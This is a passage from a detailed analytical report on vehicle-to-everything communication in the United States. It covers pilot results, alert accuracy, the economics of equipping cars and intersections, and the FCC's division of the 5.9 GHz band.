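| Vehicle crossing at an intersection, after a software update | 6% |
| Vehicle in the blind spot or next lane | 38% |

Vehicles on highway ramps and overpasses triggered many of the early intersection alerts, though their paths could not cross the driver's. The software update removed most of these alerts. Another 22 percent of the later alerts were technically correct but probably useless, such as when a driver was turning right and would not have crossed the other vehicle's path.

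The system that warned drivers about vehicles ahead often misidentified the lane. The other vehicle was in the driver's path in 40 percent of alerts about moving vehicles but only 10 percent of alerts about stopped vehicles, probably because the system gave alerts about stopped vehicles from further away, where small position errors matter more. Roadside signal messages also depend on identifying the right lane.

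Missed warnings were much less common. The evaluators found none for vehicles ahead, one for the blind spot and 11 possible ones for cars starting into an intersection from a stop. This suggests that the designers had set the systems to warn too often rather than too rarely.

Nodine and colleagues watched drivers' reactions to 2,384 alerts and found no case in which an alert made driving less safe. If the alerts were independent, probably no more than about one in 800 caused visible harm, but this doesn't show that the alerts prevented any crashes. Eighteen percent of drivers found the warnings distracting, and many listed false alerts as a major problem. However, drivers with a higher share of false alerts were not significantly less likely to want the system in their own car. More than half of drivers said they would not use the technology if it shared their location and travel patterns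 with businesses, the government and other organisations.

The trial was far too small to measure an effect on crashes. The 420 drivers in the evaluation had the systems for about 360 vehicle-years. At the national average rate, they would have had about ten reported crashes with other light vehicles. If one in twenty of those vehicles carried a radio, the expected number of crashes in which vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication could have given a warning would be about 0.5.

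### Tampa's 21 pedestrian crashes

In 2015, the federal government chose three more pilots. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* reports that the New York City and Wyoming transport departments and Tampa's expressway authority shared $45 million, and that each chose functions to address its own traffic problems.

The best-known safety result is from Tampa, where the expressway authority estimated that a pedestrian warning had prevented 21 potential crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The department does not explain how the authority arrived at this number, and its plan gives no equivalent figure for New York or Wyoming. More generally, the department says that the pilots and earlier trials showed that V2X was feasible and had some benefits.

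A figure like Tampa's depends on a judgement about what the driver would have done without the warning, because nobody can observe a crash that did not happen. An analyst could count every case in which a driver braked after a warning and a collision had seemed likely. But many of those drivers would have seen the pedestrian anyway. If one in 20 such cases would have ended in a collision without the warning, 21 cases would amount to about one prevented crash.

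National crash rates also give reason to doubt that the system prevented 21 pedestrian crashes. On average, 1,000 American cars are involved in about 38 reported crashes a year, and only a small share of these involve pedestrians. Unless Tampa equipped many thousands of cars, its drivers would probably have had fewer than 21 pedestrian crashes even without the system. The word "potential" matters because the system may have helped in 21 risky encounters, which is useful, without preventing 21 people from being hit by cars.

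A stronger design would turn off the warnings on randomly chosen days, as in the robotaxi study proposed earlier, and compare drivers' braking and near misses with and without them.

Measuring the effect on crashes directly would require a much larger pilot. In the earlier example, V2I could address a quarter of crashes, 30 percent of those happened near a roadside unit, and warnings prevented half of that 30 percent, so equipped cars would have about 3.75 percent fewer crashes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this reduction, researchers would need to follow about 290,000 equipped cars and the same number of unequipped ones for a year. With only a few thousand cars, they would be very unlikely to detect it.

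### Buses, ambulances and speed advice

Roadside units can also save time and fuel, which researchers can measure on every trip. A bus with an onboard unit can request that a signal stay green a few seconds longer or end a red light early. An ambulance or fire engine can request that the signal stop conflicting traffic before the vehicle arrives.

Suppose priority saves a bus 30 seconds per trip, while trip times normally vary by about three minutes either way. About 570 trips with priority and 570 without would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving. A route with 100 trips a day could provide this data in under two weeks.

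The city should also measure delays to everyone else. If a signal stays green five seconds longer and spares a bus with 40 passengers a 30-second wait, the passengers save 20 minutes in total. The 13 people in ten cars on the cross street lose about one minute in total. The trade is worse for a nearly empty bus, or at a busy intersection where losing five seconds of green creates a queue that lasts several cycles.

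The same kind of test works for ambulances, because a service can compare travel times on the same road with priority on and off. The effect on patients is harder to measure because patients vary much more than trips do.

The department's 2024 plan cites emissions savings of almost 10 percent for an individual vehicle with signal speed advice. It also mentions a European study in which V2X traffic management and signal control cut CO2 emissions by up to 16 percent. The plan does not describe the traffic or the signals behind either figure.

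A rough calculation shows when a 10 percent fuel saving would be plausible. A 1,500 kg car loses about 145 kilojoules when it brakes from 50 km/h to a stop. A petrol engine that turns a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion burns about 18 millilitres to get the car back up to speed. If the car uses 8 litres per 100 km, it has to avoid one full stop every 2.3 km to save 10 percent. This is possible on a street with many fixed-time signals, but unlikely where signal timings keep changing or a queue forces the car to stop anyway. An electric car would save less because it recovers some of its braking energy.

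### The 2026 demonstrations in Texas and Utah

The V2X Accelerator is a $60 million federal programme with sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona. Each site must demonstrate that its system works safely and securely before it can receive money for the next phase. USDOT reports that the Texas A&M Transportation Institute held its demonstration on 14 July 2026 and Utah's transport department held its on 11–12 August. Maricopa County in Arizona planned to hold its own later in the year.

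Both sites cleared signals for emergency vehicles, warned drivers who were about to run a red light and demonstrated functions to protect people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Texas also demonstrated warnings for sharp curves and for right turns on red, while Utah added bus priority and traveller information. Both used vehicles with factory-installed radios as well as add-on units. Including factory-installed radios is progress, because roadside units will reach few ordinary drivers if they work only with equipment that a project has installed.

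A storm in Texas became an unplanned test of one roadside system. During the heaviest rain, drivers approaching an intersection could barely see the traffic lights, but the system still sent them the signal's state, warned of possible red-light violations and detected vulnerable road users. Heavy rain can also obscure a car's camera, so this result is relevant to automated vehicles too.

A demonstration can show that equipment from different companies works together at a particular place, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If a system works on all 50 test approaches, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent. The 18-second silence that engineers found near Park City was an intermittent fault, which a short demonstration could easily miss. A demonstration also has no comparison group, and its drivers usually know what is about to happen. USDOT's account of the two events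 includes no measurements of effects on crashes, braking or travel time.

### From a warned driver to an automated car

Many warnings help because the driver was looking at a phone, a passenger or the wrong part of the road. An automated car does not get distracted like this. If its camera has already detected a red light, a roadside message only confirms the detection. Results from red-light warnings for human drivers therefore probably overstate the benefit to automated cars, except when rain, glare or a truck hides the signal.

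Warnings about hidden road users should carry over better to automated cars, which can brake sooner and harder than a human driver might. USDOT summarises a study that replayed simulated crashes with V2V messages from the vehicle at fault. Between 37 and 86 percent of the crashes were avoidable, depending on whether the driver or the car braked and how hard. The best result came from automatic braking at 0.7 g, or about 6.9 m/s². The study also tested drivers who took 0.7 or 1.2 seconds to react. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 0.4 g needs about 41 metres to stop, while a car that brakes immediately at 0.7 g needs about 14 metres.

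For automated cars, a comparison with onboard sensors is more relevant than one with inattentive drivers. USDOT describes a study of 68 crashes and near crashes that compared a connected system with one that needed a clear line of sight. The connected system gave an average of 0.45 seconds more time to react, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres. Without the connection, the car would have had to brake an average of 2.95 m/s² harder to avoid a collision. In about four in ten events, however, the extra time was no more than a quarter of a second.

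False alerts matter more when a computer controls the brakes. A driver who hears a beep can see that the lane is empty and keep going. If an automated car had braked for every forward alert in Ann Arbor, about two-thirds of its braking would have been for vehicles outside its path. It could avoid most of this by checking its radar or cameras, since a vehicle directly ahead is usually visible. It could not check for a car hidden behind a building this way, so the updated intersection warning's 6 percent false rate could still cause unnecessary braking.

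Warnings to human drivers can also protect automated cars. If a roadside unit's warning stops a distracted driver from running a red light, it may prevent a collision with a robotaxi crossing on green. The robotaxi does not need an onboard unit to benefit.

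## Why do road authorities and carmakers wait for each other?

A roadside warning works only if a carmaker or driver pays for an onboard unit and a road authority pays for a roadside unit. Either unit is almost useless without the other, so each buyer has a reason to let the other go first. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this a "mutual dependency problem" and blames it for the scarcity of V2X on public roads, even though several companies now sell the equipment. It explains only part of the delay, because many road authorities would struggle to install and run roadside units even if every car could receive their messages.

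### When does a radio pay for itself?

Let p be the share of vehicles with a working onboard unit (the equipment rate) and q the share of intersections with a working roadside unit (the coverage). If units are distributed at random, a V2I service works in p × q of encounters between a car and an intersection, and a V2V service works in p × p of encounters between two cars. With p at 4 percent and q at 10 percent, V2I works in 0.4 percent of encounters and V2V in 0.16 percent.

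Each buyer equips one side of the link, so its chance of a working connection depends on how widely the other side is equipped. An equipped car gets messages at the 10 percent of intersections that have roadside units, and a roadside unit reaches the 4 percent of passing cars that are equipped. Suppose, with invented figures, that an onboard unit costs $200 and would be worth $1,000 to the car's owner if every intersection had a roadside unit. If its value is proportional to coverage, the onboard unit is worth more than it costs only when over 20 percent of intersections are equipped. At 10 percent coverage it is worth $100, and a carmaker that installs it loses $100 per car.

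The road authority faces the same test with p, the share of cars equipped. If a roadside unit costs $40,000 over ten years and would bring $160,000 in benefits with every car equipped, its benefits exceed its cost only when p is above 25 percent. At 4 percent, the unit brings $6,400 in benefits against its $40,000 cost.

Both buyers are therefore right not to buy. But if all cars and intersections already had radios, both would be right to keep buying them, since each onboard unit would be worth $800 more than it cost and each roadside unit $120,000 more. Having no radios and having them everywhere are both stable. The tipping point is where 25 percent of cars and 20 percent of intersections have them. Above both figures, each purchase makes the next more attractive, while below both, nobody replaces worn-out equipment and the system shrinks.

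If only one figure is high enough, the result depends on whether the other reaches its threshold before the first falls too low. Suppose coverage is 30 percent but only 4 percent of cars have radios. Carmakers start equipping every new car, which adds about 5.5 percentage points a year in the United States, while cities stop replacing broken roadside units. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists a lifetime of 10 to 20 years for these units. If they last ten years and a tenth of the original units fail each year, coverage drops below 20 percent after a little over three years. By then about 22 percent of cars have radios, just short of the 25 percent needed, so the system declines. If the units last 20 years, the share of cars with radios passes 25 percent almost three years before coverage drops below 20 percent.

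Road authorities choose where to install roadside units, so they can reach more traffic with fewer of them. A city that starts with its busiest intersections might reach 30 percent of traffic by equipping 10 percent of its signals. But a carmaker usually sells the same model across a whole country, so it has to consider average coverage wherever its customers drive.

### How quickly can cars change?

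S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million light vehicles in the United States and just over 16 million new registrations in 2024, about 5.5 percent of the total. If a fifth of new vehicles had onboard units, the share of all vehicles with them would rise from zero to only about 5.5 percent in five years. It could never reach the 25 percent in the example, because only a fifth of vehicles would have units even after all the older ones were gone. If every new vehicle had a unit, the share would pass 25 percent in about four and a half years and 50 percent in about nine.

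Cars are also lasting longer. The average American car is 12.8 years old, and S&P Global Mobility's *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (2026) forecasts that the European average will pass 14 years in 2026 and reach 16 by 2034. Because cars last so long, new radios spread slowly and old ones stay on the road after the standard has changed.

### What does a roadside unit cost?

The roadside unit itself is fairly cheap. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025) gives these estimates from Tennessee:

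| Item | Cost per intersection |
|---|---|
| Roadside unit, including integration | $3,000–5,000 |
| New signal controller, if needed | $4,000–5,000 |
| Fibre connection, if needed | $20,000 or more |
| Mobile connection, if needed | $1,000–1,500, plus monthly data |
| Security certificates | $30–40 a month |
| Management system | $50–200 a month |

The two monthly fees add up to between $9,600 and $28,800 over ten years, at least about twice the price of the unit.

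The total cost of a roadside unit varies mostly with how it is connected. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Cost To Implement a Roadside Unit (RSU) Network* (2023) puts the ten-year cost per unit at $20,000 where a wired connection already exists, $36,500 with a wireless connection and $52,000 with new fibre. Each figure includes about $8,000 to buy the unit and about $9,000 to maintain it.

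Planning and testing also cost more than the radio. The National Academies' *Business Models to Facilitate Deployment of Connected Vehicle Infrastructure* (2020) estimates, from expert judgement, that roadside units make up about 15 percent of the cost of a complete project, software 25 percent and programme management 13 percent. The National Academies also report that Columbus, Ohio, expected to spend about $22,400 per site on design, equipment and installation, of which the roadside unit was $3,500, or about 16 percent. Utah's transport department estimated $1,000 per site to install 47 units for a bus line and about $2,100 per site to configure and test them.

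Estimates of upkeep costs vary widely. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Survey Study from 39 State DOTs* (2024) gives a general range of $1,800 to $3,500 per unit per year, while Columbus budgeted $1,500. A plan for Interstate 24 near Nashville allows only $250. Some of these figures probably leave out certificates, software or staff time.

Onboard units can be expensive too. Tennessee estimates that adding one to an existing vehicle costs $2,000 to $3,000, so the unit would never pay for itself if full coverage were worth $1,000. Factory installation should be much cheaper. The American safety regulator's cost forecasts for its proposed V2V rule work out to roughly $250 to $310 per new vehicle.

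### If every car had a radio tomorrow

Chajka-Cadin, Petrella and Plotnick (2020), in *Intelligent Transportation Systems Deployment*, surveyed American road and transit agencies about the barriers to V2X. Of the 475 that responded, 68 percent named limited funding, 66 percent the cost of operation and maintenance, 54 percent a lack of qualified staff, and 53 percent uncertainty about which communication technology to use. The listed answers did not include a lack of equipped cars, so the survey cannot show how many agencies were waiting for carmakers. Crawford (2021), in *Cost Benefit*, reports that the lack of equipped cars had deterred some road operators.

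Agencies already deploying V2X complained about funding and running costs about as often as other agencies did. At least for these agencies, money remained a problem after they stopped waiting for carmakers. Roadside units would be much more useful if every car had a radio, but they would still need funding.

Running costs are especially hard to fund because a one-off grant can buy equipment but cannot maintain it for ten years. Suppose the $40,000 cost of the roadside unit in the example is made up of $15,000 to buy and connect it and $2,500 a year for upkeep over ten years. Even if a grant covers the $15,000, the city gains from running the unit only when more than about 16 percent of cars can use it. If every car could use it, the unit would easily be worth its upkeep, but a city with 1,000 units would still have to find $2.5 million every year. In *Intelligent Transportation Systems*,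 a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, many state and local officials said that the benefits of traffic technology depended on sustained funding and leadership.

Staff shortages would probably get worse, because cities would need to install many more units at once. Only 7 percent of the agencies that Chajka-Cadin and colleagues surveyed had hired or were hiring people who knew about connected vehicles. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future* (2026), 11 of 24 interviewees named a skilled workforce as one of their greatest needs. A city without such staff depends heavily on its suppliers. ITS Digest's *GAO Report Outlines ITS Challenges* notes that some suppliers promise too much and that agencies then remove the disappointing systems. Cities also need expertise to catch intermittent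 faults like those in Utah, because a roadside unit can appear to work while it fails to broadcast.

The number of separate road owners would not change either. *Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023) explains that local agencies operate and maintain the state's traffic signals with help from the state transport department. A carmaker therefore can't obtain coverage across Tennessee by persuading one agency. In a country with 100 equally large cities, one city that equipped all its signals would raise the carmaker's average coverage by only one percentage point. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected & Automated Vehicle Technologies* (2024) reports that 21 percent of the state districts that manage main roads were developing, testing or deploying V2X in 2023, but local agencies were much less active. *Synergizing Roadway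 Infrastructure Investment with Digital Infrastructure for Infrastructure-Based Connected Vehicle Applications* (2018) describes carmakers' reluctance to depend on public agencies as understandable, because public infrastructure was not ready.

Much of the benefit also goes to people who don't pay for it. If a roadside unit prevents a crash, the drivers, their insurers and their employers save money, while the city may save only the cost of sending a fire engine. If only $10,000 of the unit's $160,000 in benefits reached the city's budget, the city would lose money on a $40,000 unit however many cars were equipped. This need not stop cities, which still buy guardrails and streetlights, but it makes V2X easier to postpone when money is short. Carmakers have a similar problem. If buyers would pay only $300 for a feature worth $1,000 to society at full coverage, a carmaker would need 67 percent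 coverage, rather than 20 percent, to recover the cost of a $200 unit.

Fear of liability could grow as more cars are equipped to receive messages from the road, because more drivers and driving systems would act on each error. A city that wrongly reports that the space behind a van is empty might have to defend itself in court after a crash. The survey by Chajka-Cadin and colleagues did not offer liability as a separate answer, but 38 percent of agencies chose legal, policy or regulatory issues at the state or local level. A city could reduce this risk by broadcasting only hazards, never that a space is clear, but it would then give up the messages that let an automated car keep its speed.

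Universal onboard units would most reduce the obstacle of uncertainty about the radio standard, because a city could buy equipment that matched the cars. Choosing the wrong standard can be expensive. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units* (2025) puts the cost of converting 125 units on Interstate 24 at about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each, although its itemised list gives only $950,000 for the conversion.

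A city loses little by waiting while few cars have radios. If 4 percent of cars are equipped, the roadside unit in the example brings only $640 in benefits a year. If there is a 30 percent chance that a new standard will force the city to spend $10,000 on a replacement, the expected loss is $3,000, or almost five years of benefits. If every car were equipped, the unit would bring $16,000 a year, and the city would lose far more by waiting than by replacing the radio. Uncertainty about standards therefore does more harm when few cars are equipped.

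Onboard sensors would keep improving regardless. If better cameras and automatic braking reduced the added value of an onboard radio from $1,000 to $400, a $200 unit would need 50 percent coverage to break even. At $200 or less, it would never be profitable. The remaining benefit would come mainly from information about hidden road users and signal timings, which favours equipping a few well-chosen intersections over putting a radio on every pole.

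### Mandates, subsidies and ratings

A law that requires onboard units in all new cars solves the carmakers' half of the problem. It can even prompt investment before it takes effect. For *The Impact of a Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications Rulemaking* (Bayless, Guan and colleagues, 2016), researchers interviewed nearly half of the roughly 100 companies they had identified in the car, electronics and road equipment industries. Most of those interviewed were ready to invest, but only if they expected a federal rule.

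Their adoption model forecast that such a rule would put radios in 60 percent of American vehicles by 2029. They expected drivers to add radios to older cars as the network became more useful, just as drivers had bought portable satellite navigation devices. Without those add-on sales, radios would reach 80 percent of vehicles fifteen years later. The rule never took effect, so the forecast was never tested. The assumption that drivers would buy add-on radios looks optimistic, given that Tennessee still estimates each one costs $2,000 or more.

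Expected coverage matters because a car stays on the road for many years. If coverage is 10 percent today but a buyer trusts that it will rise steadily to 50 percent over the car's life, the average is 30 percent and the $200 unit is worth $300. A road authority could therefore persuade carmakers with a funded, binding schedule long before it finished the work. An aspirational target would be much less persuasive, because carmakers know that a later budget can easily cancel it.

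Subsidies can cover each buyer's losses until the system passes the tipping point. In the example, paying carmakers the missing $100 per car for 16 million cars would cost $1.6 billion a year. Roadside units fall short by $33,600 per intersection, so raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent in a city with 1,300 signals would require about $4.4 million. Hundreds of cities would have to do the same before most carmakers noticed.

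In the United States, supporting roads alone has not been enough to get most carmakers to adopt V2X. According to GAO, the federal government had provided over $800 million in research grants for connected vehicles, and transport agencies in 38 states held radio licences in September 2022. Yet GAO (2022) found that few carmakers had produced vehicles that could exchange safety messages. Many road agencies had therefore prepared for V2X without getting compatible cars in return. However, an agency can hold a licence without having working roadside units, so this doesn't show that carmakers would ignore widespread coverage. In AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Comments on USDOT V2X Deployment Plan*, the association of state road authorities asks for dedicated federal funding and wants carmakers to commit to V2X as they have to electric vehicles.

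A safety rating, by contrast, can reward the carmaker before there is any coverage. Suppose a crash-test organisation gives extra points for V2X warnings, and the better rating lets a carmaker charge $150 more. The radio costs $200, so it then needs to provide only $50 of other value, and it pays for itself at 5 percent coverage. But carmakers may install whatever earns the points at the lowest cost, including radios that do little on real roads.

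*A Survey and Insights on Deployments of the Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggests that insurance discounts could encourage buyers. A discount of $20 a year would pay for a $200 unit in ten years. But an insurer would normally offer it only if equipped cars had fewer crashes, and the units can't prevent crashes without roadside coverage or other equipped cars. Unless a government required or paid for the discount, it would probably come too late to get adoption started.

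### Starting where one owner has both sides

Buses and emergency vehicles avoid much of the problem because local government often controls both the vehicles and the signals. If a city equips every bus on a route and every signal along it, p and q are both 100 percent for that service, even if few private cars have radios. Cities already seem to prefer this approach. Among the 57 state districts that were developing, testing or deploying V2X on main roads in 2023, 21 were using it to clear signals for emergency vehicles and 16 to give priority to buses, more than for any other function.

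Suppose a route has 20 buses and 30 signals with existing wired connections. At $3,000 per bus and $20,000 per signal over ten years, the system costs about $68,000 a year, including the buses' certificates. If it saves 30 seconds on each of 100 daily trips, it saves about 300 bus-hours a year, worth about $46,000 to the bus company at an assumed $150 per hour. Counting the time of 20 passengers per bus, valued at $10 an hour, raises the total benefit to about $106,000. The project is therefore worthwhile for the city as a whole, but the department that pays for it may lose money.

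Actual savings vary widely. The department's 2026 report describes a test in Georgia in which signal priority cut stops by more than 40 percent and travel time by more than 13 percent for connected school buses. In Salt Lake City, data from a V2X priority system helped engineers retime 30 signals, but bus reliability improved by less than 3 percent. Cities can also give buses priority with older equipment, so they should credit V2X only with its improvement over those systems.

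Once a city has installed radios for buses, adding signal messages for cars costs much less than starting from nothing. The city still has to provide accurate lane maps and tested signal timings, which a simple bus request may not require. But because the connection is already paid for, the extra work can pay off with fewer than 25 percent of cars carrying radios.

Another option is to equip heavy trucks first, as Sagit Adler proposes, writing for the V2X chipmaker Autotalks. Autotalks would profit from this plan, but there is a good argument for it. Bayless and colleagues note that large commercial vehicles make up less than a tenth of new vehicle sales but do a disproportionately large share of the driving. A radio in a truck therefore passes more roadside units per year than one in a typical car.

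Electronic tolling shows that roads and vehicles can adopt matching radios on a large scale. The American E-ZPass system had 63 million tags in 2024 and worked with 36 agencies in 20 states, according to the department's 2026 report. The first driver with a tag could pay without stopping at an equipped toll plaza, even if no other car had one. The toll agency collected the money, so it had a direct reason to maintain its equipment. V2I functions such as signal countdowns could also help a lone equipped car. Giving cities a similar reason to maintain their equipment is harder, because they earn nothing when a driver avoids a red light. Functions that use a car's existing mobile connection could make adoption easier still, since the first buyer would not need a new radio.

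### Do robotaxi fleets change the calculation?

A robotaxi fleet barely changes a city's equipment rate. If a company runs 1,000 robotaxis in a city with 400,000 cars, and each drives four times as far as a private car, the robotaxis make up about 1 percent of traffic, far below the 25 percent in the example.

*A Survey and Insights on Deployments of the Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* found no viable business model for V2X and described private investment in the first roadside units as seemingly impossible. A large robotaxi company could be an exception, because it can equip its whole fleet in one decision, without waiting years for private owners to replace their cars. It also knows which intersections delay its cars, and it keeps the money it saves by removing those delays.

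Suppose a roadside unit saves each passing robotaxi five seconds, and an hour of a robotaxi's time is worth $30. Each pass is then worth about 4 cents, so a unit that costs $4,000 a year pays for itself with about 260 passes a day. If the 1,000 cars each drive 80,000 km a year and meet a signal every 500 metres, the average signal in a city with 1,300 signals gets about 340 passes a day, so even a unit at an average intersection would cover its cost to the company. But if the saving is only one second, a unit needs about 1,300 passes a day, which only the busiest intersections would get.

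The company would still need the city's permission to mount equipment on its poles and connect to its signal controllers. Rivals could also receive the broadcasts without paying, so the first company might prefer to improve its own software or share detections among its cars over the mobile network. A city could solve this by installing the units itself and charging all robotaxi companies a fee. The city might also have the companies' cars check the signal messages, since several hundred passes a day would reveal many errors.

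Cities and robotaxi companies show little sign of planning around each other. In the department's 2026 interviews, private companies mentioned automated vehicles as a common trend, but other groups did not.

Jacksonville, Florida, uses the single-owner approach on a small scale. In June 2025, its transport authority launched automated shuttles on a three-mile (5 km) downtown loop as part of a project that also includes V2I communication, pedestrian detectors and flood sensors. The authority can choose vehicles and roadside equipment together because it runs the service on a known route. A robotaxi company that wanted the same arrangement in several cities would have to negotiate with each one, and its cars would still have to drive safely in cities that refused.

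## Why has deployment in the United States taken so long?

In 1999, the FCC reserved radio frequencies for communication between vehicles and roads, but carmakers have put the necessary radios in very few American cars. The federal government caused part of the delay. It proposed to require radios in new cars but never did, and it rejected one radio standard four years before it finished the rules for the next. But carmakers and road authorities had installed little equipment in the two decades before that rejection, when the whole band was available to them.

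### A band without a requirement

The reserved band ran from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz, a width of 75 megahertz (MHz). A wider band lets more radios send messages at the same time. Licence holders did not have to bid for these frequencies at auction, as mobile phone companies usually do for theirs. The reservation made direct V2X possible, but it hardly changed anyone's reasons for waiting. The first carmaker to install radios would still have had almost nothing to communicate with.

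For the first decade after radio spectrum was reserved for vehicle communication, companies had no finished standard to build to. The DSRC radio standard dates from 2010, and the large trial in Ann Arbor began in 2012. The first proposal to require radios in cars came more than 17 years after the reservation.

### The radio requirement that never took effect

In January 2017, NHTSA published a proposed rule that would have required V2V radios in all new light vehicles. The agency expected the rule to cost about $4 to $5 billion a year, or roughly $250 to $310 per vehicle, and eventually to save about 1,000 to 1,400 lives a year.

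A requirement would have removed the disadvantage of going first. A carmaker that installed a $250 radio voluntarily had to charge more than its competitors or earn less. Under the rule, all carmakers would have faced a similar cost. Road authorities would also have known roughly when cars could receive their messages. On NHTSA's schedule, 27 percent of light vehicles would have had radios by 2025, slightly more than the 25 percent at which roadside units began to pay for themselves in the earlier example.

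While the proposal was pending, however, carmakers had another reason to wait. A company that sold a million cars a year would have spent at least $250 million a year on radios, and the final rule might have required different ones. It could legally wait and save the money.

NHTSA left the proposal unfinished for almost seven years and formally withdrew it in November 2023. The U.S. Department of Transportation says NHTSA withdrew it because the FCC would soon stop allowing DSRC, the radio type in the proposal. This explains why NHTSA could not adopt the original rule in 2023, but not why it failed to finish the rule in 2017 or 2018, before the FCC proposed to divide the band.

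### The FCC divides the band

The FCC made that proposal in 2019 and adopted it in 2020. It opened the lower 45 MHz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and kept the upper 30 MHz for vehicles and roads, which would have to switch from DSRC to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) restates its reasons. The DSRC services it had expected in 1999 had not materialised in 20 years, and other technologies could provide many of the same safety features or already did. The extra 45 MHz would also give Wi-Fi wider channels, which allow faster connections with less delay. The FCC expected the change to bring $17.2 billion in benefits between 2022 and 2025, and thought a $500 million estimate of the costs was probably too high.

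Defenders of the band replied that uncertainty over the rules had deterred investment. In 2020, before the final decision, the carmakers' trade association promised to install 5 million V2X devices within five years if the FCC left the band alone, according to a news story reposted by techyes. The association described this as more than 50 times the number already on the road, which implies fewer than 100,000 at the time.

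Both sides could cite that promise. It suggests that the threat to the band was holding back investment, but it also confirms that the band was nearly empty after two decades. Even 5 million devices would have reached only about 2 percent of American vehicles. Carmakers made the promise when they were about to lose the frequencies, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done without that threat.

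Whether the band is worth more for Wi-Fi or for V2V also depends on the period considered. The FCC's estimate for Wi-Fi comes to about $4.3 billion a year. NHTSA valued its proposed V2V rule at $55 to $74 billion a year, but only once practically every vehicle had the technology. For 2025, it expected about 2 percent of the eventual reduction in crashes, worth roughly $1.3 to $1.7 billion. Wi-Fi therefore looks more valuable over five years, but V2V could be worth much more over forty if the government required the radios and NHTSA's forecast was right. The FCC could accommodate both uses, since basic V2V messages can still use the remaining 30 MHz.

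The smaller band may limit more advanced functions. ITE told the FCC that the country would probably lose collective perception messages, the object lists described earlier. Roadside units may still be able to send these lists, because the object list in the Beijing recordings needed only about 0.03 megabits per second, or 2 percent of the 1.6 megabits per second that the C-V2X radios in *CooperScene* achieved. Congestion is more likely when hundreds of cars near an intersection each broadcast their own lists.

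ITS America and AASHTO, the association of state road authorities, asked a federal appeals court to cancel the transfer of the 45 MHz. An amateur radio group asked it to overturn the whole decision. The court rejected all their arguments in 2022. Carmakers had separately asked the FCC to reconsider, and it refused in March 2024. These challenges prolonged the uncertainty the industry was complaining about, though they may have been reasonable. The FCC blames the challenges for postponing some of the benefits it expected.

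### Four years between two standards

The FCC chose C-V2X in 2020 but did not set the technical rules for using it, such as how strongly a radio could transmit. Until those rules took effect, anyone who wanted to use C-V2X in the band needed special permission, called a waiver. According to 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, a group of carmakers, state transport departments and others requested waivers at the end of 2021. The FCC granted the first 14 in April 2023, about 16 months later. It had granted 50 by April 2024 and granted more that July.

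A city that wanted roadside units in 2021 could therefore either wait or buy DSRC equipment that it would have to replace. Carmakers had even less reason to install radios, because a DSRC radio in a new car could become useless long before the car wore out, and few intersections could legally broadcast to a C-V2X radio.

The waivers let users start work before the FCC adopted final rules, but limited them to 20 of the 30 MHz and required them to comply with whatever rules followed. A city that started early therefore risked having to modify its equipment a year or two later. In the end, the FCC let compliant equipment approved under the waivers stay in use.

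### The final rules

The FCC adopted the final rules on 20 November 2024. They took effect on 11 February 2025, according to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850–5.925 GHz Band; Correction* (2025). From that date, the FCC issued new licences only for C-V2X. Existing DSRC licences end on 14 December 2026.

Most road agencies and companies that commented on the schedule accepted a two-year transition. Utah's transport department considered anything shorter unacceptable because it needed time to replace its DSRC system. It pointed out that nobody could switch off its onboard units remotely, and planned to replace them at night to limit disruption. The FCC required no particular method for retiring onboard units, since they would cause little interference once the DSRC roadside units were gone.

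The most disputed question was who should pay for new equipment. Utah wanted the companies and users that benefited from the extra Wi-Fi spectrum to pay. It cited a precedent from the 1990s, when users of microwave links received compensation for vacating spectrum for mobile phones. The cable industry's association replied that DSRC licence holders had failed to make meaningful use of the band for 20 years. It also saw no practical way to collect the money, since Wi-Fi users include schools, hospitals and anyone who buys a router.

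The FCC sided with the cable industry and provided no reimbursement. It reasoned that licence holders do not own their frequencies and had had several years to plan for the change. This is a fair legal argument, but it creates a poor incentive, because cities that had followed federal encouragement to install DSRC had to pay twice, while cities that had waited had no equipment to replace. On Interstate 24 in Tennessee, replacement cost about $14,400 per roadside unit. Cities that paid twice will want more evidence before they adopt a new technology early again.

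Commenters also disagreed about advertising and other commercial uses. Two consumer groups wanted the FCC to ban these uses because they suspected that companies would use free public-safety spectrum for whatever earned money fastest. ITS America argued that commercial services could give owners of private fleets a reason to install radios. For example, if a radio cost $200 and earned $100 from parking payments, its safety benefits would need to be worth only $100 to cover the rest. The FCC did not ban commercial uses but gave safety messages priority.

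C-V2X is a family of standards, and it remains uncertain which version companies should use. Releases 14 and 15 build on 4G mobile technology, while Release 16 adds a 5G version. The chipmaker Autotalks told the FCC that these releases could not communicate with each other and asked it to specify which ones to use. T-Mobile warned that naming a release would keep the technology from advancing. The FCC did not name one and wrote that it expected the industry to keep old and new equipment compatible.

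If the industry fails to do this, a city could again end up with the wrong radio. Roadside units could carry radios for both versions, and the two could operate side by side because the rules let users divide the band into 10 MHz channels. But each version would then have less spectrum, and every roadside unit would cost more.

### The 2024 national plan

In August 2024, three months before the FCC adopted the final rules, the U.S. Department of Transportation published its plan for deploying V2X nationwide. The National Highway System, which appears in the table, consists of the interstates and other major roads.

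| Target | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Signalised intersections with V2X in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| All the nation's intersections with V2X | No target | 40% | 75% |
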